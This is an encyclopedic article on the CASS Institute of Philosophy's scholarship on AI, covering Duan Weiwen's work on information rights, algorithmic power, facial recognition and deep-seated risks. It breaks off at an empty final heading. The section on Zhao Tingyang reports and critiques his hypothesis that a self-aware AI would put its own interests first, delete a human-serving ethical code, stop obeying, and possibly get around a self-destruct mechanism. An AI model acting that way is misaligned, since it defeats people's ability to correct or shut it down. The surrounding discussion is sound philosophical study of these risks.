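# The CASS Institute of Philosophy and its scholarship on AI ethics and risk

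## The institute, its research center and its scholars of technology

The Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state research institute in Beijing. Scholars in its department for the philosophy of science and technology have written about the internet, big data and artificial intelligence. They ask who may collect information about people and what happens to people when software ranks and sorts them. They also ask which dangers come from a technology as a whole rather than from its misuse, and whether a machine could one day have a will of its own. The best-known of these writers on AI is Duan Weiwen, who trained in physics before turning to philosophy.

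Readers outside China tend to wonder whether the institute's philosophers contributed to the Chinese government's ethics rules for AI, since the institute belongs to the same state. An essay by a philosopher at the institute is not a government position, nor is it the work of CASS as a whole. CASS has dozens of other institutes, including an Institute of Law whose scholars led the drafting of a model AI statute.

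### A state academy

The state created CASS in May 1977 by separating the Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences, which dated from 1955, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The older academy kept the natural sciences. The two academies' English names are easy to confuse.

Figures for the size of CASS vary by date. *CASS*, a profile by the International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences (CIPSH) from Wang Weiguang's time as CASS president (2013 to 2018), lists 38 research institutes, 3,600 staff and about 100 journals. An apparently later entry on South-South Galaxy, a United Nations platform for cooperation among developing countries, lists 41 institutes, about 4,000 full-time employees and 173 "nonphysical" research centers. In Chinese academic usage, a nonphysical center has a name and a director but usually no permanent staff of its own. Both pages list six academic divisions,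 one of which covers philosophy and literature.

The Institute of Philosophy is part of CASS, a state academy that formally ranks as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet. CASS's president, Gao Xiang, is also its Communist Party secretary, and the academy's party committee has the final say when CASS elects scholars to its highest academic title. The academy's duties include ideology as well as research. South-South Galaxy lists contributions to the theory of "socialism with Chinese characteristics" among the academy's achievements, alongside advice on economic policy and law.

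Between December 2002 and April 2016, 32 of the scholars who briefed the Politburo at its study sessions came from CASS, more than from any other organization. CASS also faces pressure from the Party. In 2014 Zhang Yingwei, the official who oversaw CASS for the Party's disciplinary commission, accused the academy of having "ideological problems" and being infiltrated by foreign forces. In 2017 CASS opened a new body to evaluate social science research, and CIPSH's *CASS Establishes Academy for Social Sciences Evaluation* presents this partly as a response to requirements that Xi Jinping had set out at a symposium in 2016.

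None of this determines what a given philosopher writes about algorithms, but it limits what a reader can infer from what the philosopher leaves out. If a CASS author criticizes companies by name but government programs only in general terms, that is weak evidence of what the author thinks of the programs. The count of Politburo briefings is also weak evidence of influence on AI policy, because it covers every subject on which CASS scholars spoke and ends in 2016, before most of China's AI rules existed.

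### The institute, its journals and Duan's colleagues

The Institute of Philosophy covers far more than technology. Its director, Zhang Zhiqiang, works on the history of Chinese philosophy, modern Chinese thought and Chinese Buddhism, according to the World Humanities Report's *ZHANG Zhiqiang*. Zhang is also editor in chief of the institute's main journal, *Philosophical Research* (哲学研究). The institute's other general journal is *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态).

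Chinese philosophers treat *Philosophical Research* as a leading place to publish, but firm evidence of its rank is limited. Wang Yajuan, a philosopher at Nankai University, calls it "a core journal in Chinese philosophy" in a CV on a University of the Aegean website, but she has published in it herself. Higher Education Press, not the institute, publishes *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*, an English-language journal that foreign readers may encounter first.

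Three other philosophers long associated with the institute are important to its arguments about technology. Zhao Tingyang, a political philosopher best known for reviving the classical idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven") as a theory of world order, has also written about AI. Gan Shaoping works on ethics, especially applied ethics. Qiu Renzong, a philosopher of science and medicine, helped establish bioethics as a subject in China.

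### From dialectics of nature to science, technology and society

Duan has also directed the CASS Research Center for Science, Technology and Society. The center is named after an international field, usually shortened to STS, that studies how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. Sociologists and historians have had a large part in the field in Europe and North America. In China, philosophers entered it early because of a Marxist discipline called dialectics of nature (自然辩证法).

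Santos, Sharif and Xing (2023), in *Translating STS in China*, trace dialectics of nature to an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels, which appeared in Chinese in 1932. After 1949 the new government recognized it as an independent discipline and included it in the national science plan of 1956. The discipline lent scientific legitimacy to Party policy and gave the Party a way to control scientists by sorting "good" science from "bad". In 1981 it became a compulsory course for postgraduates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine. Over the next two decades it merged into a broader and less doctrinaire discipline, the philosophy of science and technology, which is also the name of Duan's department.

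Sociologists had no such base. Tang (2000) recalls in *对八十年代中国大陆科学社会学研究的回顾与反思*, a review of Chinese sociology of science in the 1980s, that the authorities had abolished sociology as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Nobody could openly practice a sociology of science until sociology returned in 1979. Even afterwards, Tang judges, the field received steadier support from the dialectics of nature than from sociologists.

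When STS reached China in the 1980s, philosophers were the obvious people to take it up. The dialectics of nature unit at Tsinghua University opened the country's first STS institute in 1985. A national symposium followed in Wuhan in 1993, and from about 2000 to 2005 scholars argued over what to call the field and whether to make it a separate discipline. Zeng Guoping, a philosopher at Tsinghua, wanted an independent discipline modeled on the department at Cornell University, with Chinese Marxism among its foundations. Wu Guosheng, a historian of science at Peking University, wanted STS to remain a field open to many disciplines. Guo Guichun, a philosopher at Shanxi University, and colleagues suspected that the proposal for an independent discipline was a way for philosophers of science and technology to protect their academic rank with a fashionable foreign label.

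The dispute mattered because official recognition decides which subjects can train students and compete for grants in their own name. As of 2022, Santos and colleagues saw no sign of the discipline Zeng's side wanted, and the Tsinghua institute had closed in 2018. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *当代中国 STS 理论进路及自主构建范式研究*, a survey of STS in China, report that STS has since become a second-level discipline, but under the history of science and technology rather than philosophy. They count three coexisting approaches, one philosophical, one sociological and one historical.

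Zhang and Yao also write that too many studies in the field interpret foreign theories without applying them to Chinese conditions, and that too many discuss "science and society" in general, with little analysis of how a particular technology takes hold. It is fair to judge the institute's work on AI, which borrows a good deal from European philosophy, by the same standards.

### The research center

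The history of the CASS center is hard to establish. The Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan*, a biography from Duan's time as a fellow of that think tank in 2020 and 2021, names Duan as the center's director but gives no founding date or founder. Neither Zhang and Yao's survey nor Tang's review mentions the center. If Santos and colleagues are right that Tsinghua's institute was the first of its kind in China, the CASS center was probably founded after 1985. No source found so far narrows the founding date beyond the range of 1985 to 2020.

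Yin Dengxiang (殷登祥) is the most likely founder of the center, but the evidence is circumstantial. Yin published the first part of an article on STS and its history in *Philosophical Trends* in August 1994, an article on the field's aims and content in *Philosophical Research* that November, and an introductory book on STS in 1997. Yin was therefore arguing for STS in both of the institute's journals only a year after the Wuhan symposium, well before the dispute over its name. None of these publications shows that Yin set up the center or ran it.

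Yin's work shows that ethics belonged to this program before AI became a major topic. Yin's undated essay *科学伦理学及其对我国现代化的作用* ("The Ethics of Science and Its Role in China's Modernization"), published by CASS, calls the ethics of science an important part of STS and a branch of both the philosophy of science and general ethics. Zhang and Yao credit Yin with the argument that STS breaks with one-way explanations because it brings out both the social construction of technology and the need to govern it ethically. They place this argument in the context of two processes, science and technology becoming more social and society becoming more technological. The second process is close to the "deep technologization" that Duan later wrote about, though the resemblance may reflect the field's shared vocabulary more than Yin's direct influence.

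The best evidence of how the center relates to the department is that Duan directed both around 2020. The center's Chinese name attaches it to the academy as a whole, while the department belongs to the Institute of Philosophy. The center may well be one of the 173 nonphysical centers, in which case people with posts elsewhere in CASS would do most of its work. It would then make little sense to treat the center as a separate school of thought.

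### Duan Weiwen

Duan earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China. He has been a visiting scholar at Oxford, the Colorado School of Mines and the University of Pittsburgh. The Berggruen biography also lists him as a deputy chair of a national committee of big data experts and an editorial board member of two international journals, the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* and the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*.

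Four of his books mark out the route to AI:

| Year | Title | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Bound Time: Technology and the Human Life-World* (被捆绑的时间) | Guangdong Education Publishing House |
| 2002 | *Ethical Reflection on Cyberspace* (网络空间的伦理反思) | Jiangsu People's Publishing House |
| 2014 | *Acceptable Science: Reflection on the Foundation of Contemporary Science* (可接受的科学) | Science and Technology Press of China |
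| 2020 | *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* (信息文明的伦理基础) | Shanghai People's Press |

The "life-world" in the first title is a term from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that starts from lived experience. It means the everyday world that people take for granted before any theory. Duan wrote about technology and ordinary life, and then about the ethics of the internet, well over a decade before the current wave of AI. The 2020 book is the main source for his account of information rights and the power of algorithms.

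At the Berggruen Institute, Duan took up a narrower subject, facial recognition. Duan planned to compare attitudes to the technology in other societies, draw on China's own culture and philosophy, and lead the drafting of a comprehensive report. Zhang and Yao find that Chinese STS lacks this kind of study of a single technology in use. The biography describes only the plan, so it is not evidence that the report appeared or that anyone in government read it.

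The larger project of these years, on the "intelligence revolution", ran from 2017 to 2022 with Duan as chief researcher. Its full title translates roughly as "Philosophical research on the intelligence revolution and the prospect of humanity's deep technologization" (智能革命与人类深度科技化前景的哲学研究). Deep technologization is Duan's term for a condition in which science and technology reach far enough into life, thought and social order to remake them. The title therefore places AI within a broader change in human beings and their societies, rather than presenting it as another product to regulate.

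The project was a major project of the National Social Science Fund. The office that handles the fund's work sits within the Communist Party's Publicity Department, so a Party body had a role in supporting philosophical research on AI several years before ChatGPT. The funding shows official interest in the subject, but not endorsement of Duan's conclusions, which the funders could not have known in 2017. Major projects also cover many subjects besides AI. Zhang and Yao's survey of STS, for instance, came out of another major project, on the dialectics of nature.

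Duan's current posts are less certain than his earlier ones. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence from June 2026, lists him as affiliated with CASS. The Chinese version, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, 2026), appears to place him among the expert advisers and not in the writing group. He was therefore still at the academy in mid-2026, but the listing does not show whether he still directed the department or the center.

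The department remains active. In November 2025 it helped to organize a forum in Guangzhou on quantum computing, Chinese philosophy and Marxist philosophy, where speakers also discussed algorithmic bias and who is accountable for what an AI system does. Meng Qiang, a research fellow at the Institute of Philosophy, gave one of the opening speeches. South China University of Technology's *Our Institute Successfully Hosted the Ninth High-Level Forum on Philosophy and Technology* (2026) does not mention Duan, and it does not identify Meng as the department's head. Meng's paper argued against Martin Heidegger's view that modern technology "enframes" the world, and proposed that technology be understood as a constructive way of "dwelling-together".

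## Information rights, data ethics and the power of algorithms

Duan's ethics of information starts from Heidegger's idea of enframing, which Meng Qiang argued against in Guangzhou. In a 2008 essay, *超越“知识—权力”结构的信息伦理反思* ("Reflections on Information Ethics beyond the Knowledge-Power Structure"), Duan argued that computer networks form a space where people live, and that those who control knowledge in that space gain power over everyone else. The essay appeared in an applied ethics volume that Gan Shaoping co-edited. Sun Weiping, a colleague at the institute, opened an essay on internet ethics, *直面挑战的网络伦理*, with the claim that the internet was rapidly changing how people live and act. Duan does not discuss machine learning in the 2008 essay, but much of what he later said about data and algorithms builds on it.

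### Information space

Duan uses "information space" to mean cyberspace, mobile networks and anything similar that information technology creates. In this space, the world turns into objects. Heidegger held that modern technology presents everything, including people, as stock waiting to be used, and Duan applies this idea to computing. Operators extract information from whatever they can observe, convert it into a form that a machine can calculate with, and use the result to control things in real time. Knowledge becomes a commodity, detached from the people who first had it.

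People also direct their attention in information space, and philosophers call this directedness of the mind "intentionality". For Heidegger, something physically distant becomes near when a person attends to it, and Duan thinks information works the same way. Users look for what suits their interests and put out information for others to find. In doing so they meet other people, so the space is shared. But Duan thinks they do not meet as equals, because a "worldmaking power" reshapes both what they attend to and how they relate to each other.

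The argument depends mostly on the point about attention. If people inhabit this space by attending to things, then a company that steers their attention changes how they live, even if it never forbids them anything.

### The knowledge-power structure

Duan takes the link between knowledge and power from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who compared modern social control to the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. In Duan's version, control of information and control of people reinforce each other. Users, internet providers, software and hardware makers, regulators and the state all help build information space, and those with the most knowledge and power dominate it.

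Two feedback loops keep them there. In the "technology spiral", new information technology creates demand for still more of it, which strengthens the companies that supply it. In the "market spiral", each person who joins a network makes it more valuable to the others and increases the disadvantage of staying out. To support the market spiral, Duan cites Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value to each user is proportional to the number of other users, and its total value to the square of the number of users.

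Suppose that each connection is worth one unit to each person on it:

| Users | Value to each user | Value of the whole network | Share of total value lost if one user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 999,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 99,990,000 | 0.02% |

A network with ten times as many users is worth about ten times as much to each user and about a hundred times as much overall. Ordinary users create this value by being on the network, but Duan argues that the suppliers of the technology, not the users, keep the leading position, because the market spiral runs on top of the technology spiral.

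The last column of the table, which is not part of Duan's argument, also follows from Metcalfe's law and makes his conclusion more convincing. When a network grows tenfold, a user who leaves loses ten times as much, while the departure matters only a tenth as much to the network. Users could bargain only by threatening to leave together, which is hard to organize. The law probably overstates the value of very large networks, since most users never contact most of the others, but Duan's argument depends only on bigger networks being harder to give up.

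The structure also relies on people's desires. Companies in the "attention economy" turn the attention of many people into wealth for a few, and Duan thinks the entertainment distracts people from asking whether the arrangement is legitimate. He sees some room for resistance in people's use of the internet to disclose information, defend consumers and criticize academic work. He calls this a new form of empowerment but says it can overcome the structure only "to a certain extent".

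### Four harms, and a guarded view of filtering

One of the four harms Duan names is unequal access, in the form of a digital divide and information barriers. He argues that the divide between the information-rich and the information-poor produces and reproduces social classes, so he would not expect cheaper devices alone to close it. He attributes the barriers to a pyramid-shaped distribution of power, which also governs who may obtain and publish information.

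In this part of the essay, Duan grants that stronger filtering, or even panoptic surveillance, can help protect information security. But he objects that barriers may block neutral information and new ways of creating knowledge, that filters generally leave corrosive content alone because of tangled interests, and that consumers end up paying for the system. He names no country or agency, and his objections all concern side effects. He does not argue that people have a right to read what a filter blocks, although he includes both access and publication in his list of rights later in the essay.

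Another harm is illusory identity. People build online selves from text, images and imagination, and picture themselves as others might see them. Duan thinks they can lose a coherent self in the process. A further harm is the loss of the real, an idea he takes from Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation. Online images seem more real than what they depict, and users lose track of time because they no longer see the ordinary signs of its passing.

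Addiction is the harm closest to present-day complaints about apps. Duan attributes it to the design of online games and other entertainment, which he says directly targets people's attention and desires. He compares it with drugs that act on brain chemistry. This was a good observation in 2008, since it shifts part of the blame from weak-willed users to designers. However, Duan supports all four harms with philosophy and social theory and cites no surveys or experiments, so the essay doesn't show how common they are. The claim about identity seems the weakest, since trying out several selves online may benefit some people.

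### Rights, responsibility and self-government

Duan begins his remedies with information rights. He lists access to information, publication, privacy, intellectual property, security and the preservation of cultural diversity. At a minimum these are negative rights, so others must not interfere with them. These rights come with information responsibility, which means people are accountable for what they do online, including its long-term effects offline.

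Duan then adds "justice for information ecology", modeled on environmental justice. He argues that information rights should count as natural or basic human rights because people now depend on information much as they depend on a natural environment. Some of these rights, such as access, might even become positive rights, which oblige someone to provide what the right covers. This is hard to reconcile with his other statement that information rights result from compromise among the parties, since a natural right is supposed to hold regardless of any bargain, and bargaining will favor the stronger party.

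In Duan's proposal, members of online communities govern themselves by writing rules from a rough consensus and negotiating better ones whenever a new conflict exposes a gap. Duan says this works only if the community has real means of deliberation and ethical guidance. Individuals also need an ethics of the self, a practice of reflection and self-management that owes much to Foucault. Under this ethics, people must not obstruct the legitimate fulfillment of others while pursuing their own, or damage their future capacity to develop and be happy for the sake of present pleasure.

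### From information to algorithmic power

Algorithmic power is the ability to steer people's choices and opportunities through profiling, ranking and automated decisions. In *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, Sun and Xiao (2024) trace Chinese legal scholars' interest in the term to 2018 and count more than 50 articles on it since. Most deal with legal problems such as opaque or discriminatory algorithms. Sun and Xiao cite Duan's 2018 article, "The Algorithmic Power of Data Intelligence and its Boundary Correction", as one of the few that approach algorithms through philosophical subjectivity and the protection of rights. Duan's main worry in the 2008 essay was also what happens to the person.

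Duan published *The Ethical Foundation of Information Civilization* in 2020. The Berggruen Institute lists the book without describing its argument, and the title doesn't show how far he revised his 2008 scheme. A talk he gave in Hangzhou, probably in June 2021, is better evidence of how his thinking had developed.

In that talk, which the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* summarizes, Duan spoke of people living under "the gaze of data". Digital traces make people measurable, but few people have the right to do the measuring, and most have little idea where the data comes from. He illustrated profiling with soccer. If more men than women watch Argentine matches, a system will probably label anyone who watches them as male. If 70 of every 100 viewers are men, the system mislabels 30 women, but its operator may be satisfied, because the operator wants a useful guess and doesn't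 need to understand any particular viewer.

Wrong guesses about a person can last. Duan called data a new "skin", and he called an unfavorable record that a person cannot remove a "data scar". He also thought people worry about the wrong part of privacy. They fear someone will read their messages, but most data analysis uses metadata, such as the time, length and location of a call. A law that protected only the content of messages would therefore miss much of the problem.

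These points complicate consent, since people cannot give informed consent to inferences they don't know about. Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, described a partial answer at the same forum. China's Personal Information Protection Law, then close to adoption, paired consent with limits on how detailed a profile may be. Xu also listed rights to have automated decisions explained, to refuse them and to have a human intervene. These rights are more specific than anything in Duan's 2008 list.

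On accountability, Duan said that developers must establish whether an algorithm is interpretable and transparent before it is widely applied, because abstract norms are not enough (discussion recorded in Jia, 2020, *Research ethics*). According to its abstract, Duan's *Ethical Calibration for an Intelligent Analysis Society* (2022) describes intelligent surveillance as "speculative cognition", which guesses at what people are doing, may misread them, and may then interfere with their agency. In a 2024 article for the journal *智能社会研究*, he applied the idea of accountability to large AI models in finance.

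### Facial recognition as a test

No published version of Duan's planned report on facial recognition has been found, and the summary of his Hangzhou talk does not mention the technology. Facial recognition is still a good test of his concepts because China uses it so widely. In *FRT Regulation in China*, Lee and Zhou describe a national surveillance architecture alongside everyday uses in banking, transport, online payment and residential security. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), a US foundation that promotes democracy abroad, reports that Chinese authorities use cameras alongside more sophisticated AI surveillance systems called "city brains".

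Some of Duan's ideas fit facial recognition well. A camera system turns a face into data that a computer can compare, which is what he meant by making the world into objects. The data scar is worse than with most records because a face is harder to change than a password. The market spiral fits less well. It may help explain why people accept face payment once shops and friends use it, but a street camera works without anyone signing up, and the ethics of the self doesn't help a passerby.

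Chinese law also treats facial recognition by businesses differently from surveillance by the government. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes a visitor's 2019 lawsuit against a Hangzhou wildlife park that had introduced facial recognition at its entrance. The visitor won, and other cases followed. In a survey the same year, more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from the technology. Lawmakers then tightened the rules on biometric data. But MERICS also found that the emerging rules left the government with almost unrestrained power to collect data for public security, and that several video surveillance projects required software to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

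Better engineering would not resolve a case like that. Liu Bing and colleagues (2024) recommend privacy protection and fairness testing throughout the life of a biometric system, using the facial recognition of Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, as their example. Fairness tests can reveal that a system misidentifies one group more often than another, but when the purpose is to single out an ethnic group, a more accurate system does more harm. Sun and Xiao argue more generally that engineers can answer for an algorithm's accuracy but cannot decide which street corner to monitor.

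### When rights conflict

Duan gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the rights he lists. The operator of a street camera, for example, will appeal to the right to security, while the people it films appeal to the right to privacy. Access can conflict with intellectual property in the same way. His principle that nobody may obstruct the "legitimate" fulfillment of others doesn't help much, because the dispute is usually about which claim is legitimate.

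The best reply is that Duan offers a procedure and never meant the list to work as a code. People who have to live together can negotiate rules for conflicts that no philosopher foresaw. Justice for information ecology also suggests a rough order of priority, in which information people need to live should come before, say, a publisher's commercial interest. The assessment Xu described, of whether a use of personal data is legal, appropriate and necessary, would add some precision. The wildlife park fails on necessity if a ticket or card can control entry just as well.

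This reply works for the park case but only partly for the street case. Police searching for a missing child may have no substitute for the cameras, and nobody negotiates with the people in the street. Someone still has to decide how much privacy a given gain in security is worth, and Duan's scheme provides no method for deciding this.

### Companies and the state

A second objection is that self-discipline and local communities are too weak for the opponents Duan describes, as his own account of the two spirals suggests. *解蔽数智时代的算法权力及其抽象统治* (2025), a Chinese article on algorithms and capital, adds that some people recognize the domination but accept it as a rational compromise. More self-awareness would not change their situation.

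Legal scholars have proposed stronger measures. Chen Canqi (2023), of Xiangtan University, would give individuals new rights against platforms, impose special duties on "gatekeeper" companies and step up antitrust enforcement. Yang Jian (2022), of Nanjing Normal University, argues that AI changes the balance of power between the public and those who govern it, so both technology companies and the government have a duty to win back public trust. Wang Xixin (2025), of Peking University, warns that when governments build digital infrastructure with private firms, public decisions can gradually pass to those firms, leaving nobody clearly answerable.

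In Duan's defense, he never claimed that self-discipline would be enough. The 2008 essay also calls for grassroots power to restrain hierarchical power, and by the time of the Hangzhou talk he wanted a new social contract for a society of data and AI surveillance. Public pressure has also worked at times. MERICS credits consumer backlash with a key role in holding Chinese technology companies to account for privacy violations, and a single visitor started the wildlife park case.

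That is a fair answer about companies, provided courts and regulators support the public. It is much weaker about the state, which writes the rules and is often the companies' customer. A social contract could in principle bind the state too, but the Berggruen Institute's summary of the talk does not record what Duan thought the state should give up or who could make it comply.

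## Deep-seated risks, generative AI and the prospect of machine subjects

Duan's work on information is mainly about who has power over whom. *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025) addresses dangers that could remain even if nobody abused that power. Duan's colleague Zhao Tingyang worries that a machine could become aware of itself and stop obeying. They disagree about what kind of danger AI poses, and therefore about what governments should do.

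### What makes a risk deep-seated

Duan's article concerns frontier fields such as AI and the life sciences. Its keywords include "deep technological application", apparently a translation of 深度科技化, the term in the title of his project on the intelligence revolution. "Deep technologization" is a better translation because the term describes a change in society, not just heavy use of technology. Duan may have published the article in Chinese first, but no Chinese version has been found.

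The abstract defines neither this term nor "deep-seated ethical risk", but Duan's first step makes the second fairly clear. He argues that new technology transforms the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organizations and rules through which it works. The resulting risks are structural because they come from the changed system rather than from a defect in one product or one person's misuse of it.

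Hiring software is an example, though not one of Duan's. If a program rejects qualified women, engineers can look for the fault. But if most large employers rank applicants with similar programs, applicants begin to write for the software, recruiters get out of practice at judging people, and someone who ranks low with one employer ranks low with all of them. This could happen even if every program were accurate and everyone used it as intended.

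Other Chinese scholars use the term more loosely. Yao Bingyang, Wang Huihui and Chen Qingjiang (2025) describe an "era of deep technologization" in Chinese medicine and link it to "new quality productive forces", an official slogan for growth through advanced technology. They use the term mostly as a name for the present. Duan makes a stronger claim, because he would have to show which structure had changed for any given technology.

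Second, he treats ethical norms and perceptions of risk as "collective cognition", working assumptions that the relevant groups develop together and keep updating. This recalls the self-governing online communities of his 2008 essay.

The last step is the most debatable. Duan holds that risk perception is systemic and malleable, and that it both shapes and enlarges the space for innovation. It may enlarge that space because people who understand a technology better fear the right things, so useful research meets less resistance. But a company could also enlarge it by persuading people to worry less about a technology that is as dangerous as before. Duan's abstract doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

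### Firm boundaries and provisional norms

Duan draws five proposals from this analysis, all meant to work before harm occurs:

- boundaries, on ethical grounds, to what scientists may investigate
- suitable thresholds in both law and ethics
- governance that is open and covers the whole field
- a public that knows more about the ethics of science and technology
- proportionality in any restrictions

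A boundary presumably marks research that nobody should do, while a threshold marks the level of risk at which a duty such as outside review begins. Proportionality usually means that a restriction should go no further than its purpose requires.

The boundaries are hard to reconcile with the provisional norms. If norms are working assumptions, a laboratory that reaches a boundary can argue that the assumption is out of date. The people who know a frontier technology best have a strong claim to be the "relevant groups" that update its norms, and they are often the people who want to cross the boundary.

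One possible solution is to make boundaries harder to change than other norms. For example, a country could ban pregnancies from gene-edited embryos while admitting that better evidence might one day justify lifting the ban. Only a public review by people outside the field could lift it, so researchers would have to treat the ban as fixed. This works less well for irreversible harms, because evidence that a boundary was too loose may come only after the harm is done.

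I can't find an equally good answer for proportionality.

Proportionality requires an estimate of the risk, and according to Duan, that estimate can itself be shaped. A regulator who has come to see a technology as fairly safe will consider strict limits disproportionate. Under loose limits, the regulator may never collect the evidence that would change this view.

### Generative AI since 2023

Duan has made few detailed public statements on generative AI. The clearest appeared in January 2024 in *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI*, a collection of 29 essays from the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. Duan made three proposals for the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong). He wanted the region to experiment with trustworthy ways of exchanging data, and to plan education, jobs and industry together around AI. He also wanted a special AI zone,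 with more adaptive industrial policies, that would attract talent from abroad and serve as a global testbed.

These are plans for regional development more than warnings. The collection's introduction lists harms, including privacy leaks, false output, bias, misuse and, in the long term, loss of human control. But it presents them as the collective concerns of more than 40 contributors, so it is unclear which ones Duan shares. A testbed suits his idea of provisional norms, since a region can try a rule and then change it. It fits less well with his thresholds, because a zone that competes for companies has a reason to keep the thresholds low.

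None of the three proposals mentions value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, and no statement by Duan on the subject has been found elsewhere. Other contributors to the WFEO collection discuss it. Jason Si and Jeff Cao of Tencent write about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they prefer. Three contributors from the China Electronics Standardization Institute want a zone in Shenzhen for testing alignment methods. Duan may see alignment as a technical detail of a larger social problem, but that is a guess.

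Apart from his 2024 article on accountability for large models in finance, the evidence is mostly his name on collective work. For example, the World Internet Conference lists him in a report on responsible generative AI but does not show what he contributed.

At a forum on May 22, 2026, Zhou Guoping, a research fellow at the institute, called AI a tool that runs on data and algorithms and said it can never take the place of real human value, as Zhou Mo (2026) reports in *Forum*. That may be true no matter what machines can do. But Zhou Guoping also described AI's strengths as storing knowledge, calculating and doing routine work. This list is too short, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

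### Zhao Tingyang on self-aware machines

In 2018, Zhao published an essay in *Philosophical Trends* on near and distant worries about AI. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced it to English readers with a comparison to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Ding lists four near-term worries: self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from one another, and AI weapons. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯 [Hou], 2022), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese AI ethics, explains the first two. Zhao thinks no rule for a self-driving car will satisfy people unless the car can protect both its passengers and a pedestrian who breaks the traffic laws. He also fears that people without work would lose the meaning of their lives, even if machines made them rich.

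The distant worry is that a machine could become a subject. Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger comes from self-consciousness, not from ability alone. In his view, a program that beats everyone at Go is still a tool, because people can control any machine that isn't aware of itself.

Self-consciousness would add the power to examine one's own system as a whole and remake it with new rules. Zhao gives language a special role here because people can use a language to describe and revise that same language. Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, that an AI with its own universal language could redefine every program it ran on.

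Zhao doubts that computers will reach this point by themselves. He compares them to mathematical systems, which in his view could not produce statements about themselves until Kurt Gödel imposed self-reference on them. This comparison is weak, because Gödel showed that ordinary arithmetic can already encode statements about its own proofs. Programs can also read and rewrite their own code, and few people think this alone makes them conscious. Self-reference is therefore too common to be the barrier that stops computers from reaching this point.

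In *人工智能的心智及其限度*, Qin Zizhong objects that Zhao defines human self-consciousness without showing how an AI would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes testing for a connected and transitive order of values, so that a mind that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. But a very simple program could rank values consistently, so Qin would need to require more than that.

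Zhao next claims that a self-aware AI would put its own interests first. If its makers had installed an ethical code that served only humans, the AI would treat the code as a virus and delete it. He also thinks that teaching AI human values is dangerous in itself, because people fight over their desires and values. This amounts to rejecting value alignment, at least for superintelligence.

These two points don't fit together well. Zhao hopes that any superintelligence will have no desires or values, but a mind with no desires would not want freedom or have a reason to delete anything. The danger then seems to come from goals that conflict with human ones, and self-awareness matters only if it comes with such goals. Zhao could reply that self-awareness always includes concern for oneself, but then he would have to give up the hope of a self-aware mind without preferences.

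Zhao concludes that humans would lose their standing in the world, even under a benevolent superintelligence. Peng Guoxiang, whose 2020 article Hou summarizes, replies from a Confucian position that this kind of fear assumes humans must be at the center, and that a conscious AI might become a friend. That is a reasonable answer to the loss of standing, but not to the possibility of extinction. The magazine *Noema* reports much less panic over existential risks from AI in China than in the West, so Zhao's alarm is somewhat unusual in China.

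Zhao's best-known remedy is a self-destruct program that goes off if an AI tries to modify its own code or remove the program. He concedes that a superintelligence might find a way around it, and that people who depended on the AI might not cope with its destruction. He thinks the only sure protection is not to build an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself. Enforcing this would require a world political system based on *tianxia*, the classical idea he revived. He does not explain how such a system could be established quickly enough if the technology arrived soon.

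Several of Zhao's assumptions about AI's capabilities are out of date. He expected AI to answer questions about the Riemann hypothesis one day, but only by computing from existing human thought. AI systems have since produced mathematical proofs that nobody had written down before. He also predicted that a computer would search forever for the last digit of pi unless people had already given it the answer. Chatbots reply that there isn't one, though they have learned from human writing about pi.

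### Pseudo-subjects and robot rights

In a 2017 article, Duan rejected the idea that AI is humanity's opponent. According to Hou, Duan argued that AI only imitates the functions of a subject and has no will or self-consciousness, so it should be called a "pseudo-subject" (疑似主体). He replaced the opposition between humans and AI with a relationship among the people who control an AI system, the AI and its designers, and ordinary users. On this view, responsibility for controlling a system is separate from responsibility for designing it, and designers owe duties to society as a whole as well as to users.

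Developers now train models on huge amounts of data and often find out afterwards how they behave, so Duan's view that AI's humanlike behavior comes from deliberate design is outdated. His claim that AI lacks a will does not depend on that view, and progress in AI's capabilities has not refuted it.

A pseudo-subject could still matter morally. Hou's survey, which covers 2017 to early 2021, cites nothing by Gan Shaoping, who would be an obvious person at the institute to discuss robot rights. It describes a 2020 article by Dai Yibin, who argues that robots cannot be moral agents because they have no mental states. Dai nevertheless thinks that people might come to have a duty to a robot that has learned language, for instance one that cares for an elderly person. The duty would come from the relationship, so the robot would not need to be conscious.

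Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, predicted in *Philosophical Research* in 2020 that some of the public would soon accept emotional robots, because people usually don't ask whether a robot's feelings are real. Chen left open whether society should accept this tendency or correct it. Duan's approach is more useful here than Zhao's, since a change in how people form attachments is a deep-seated risk whether or not the robot feels anything.

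### Social change or a rival will

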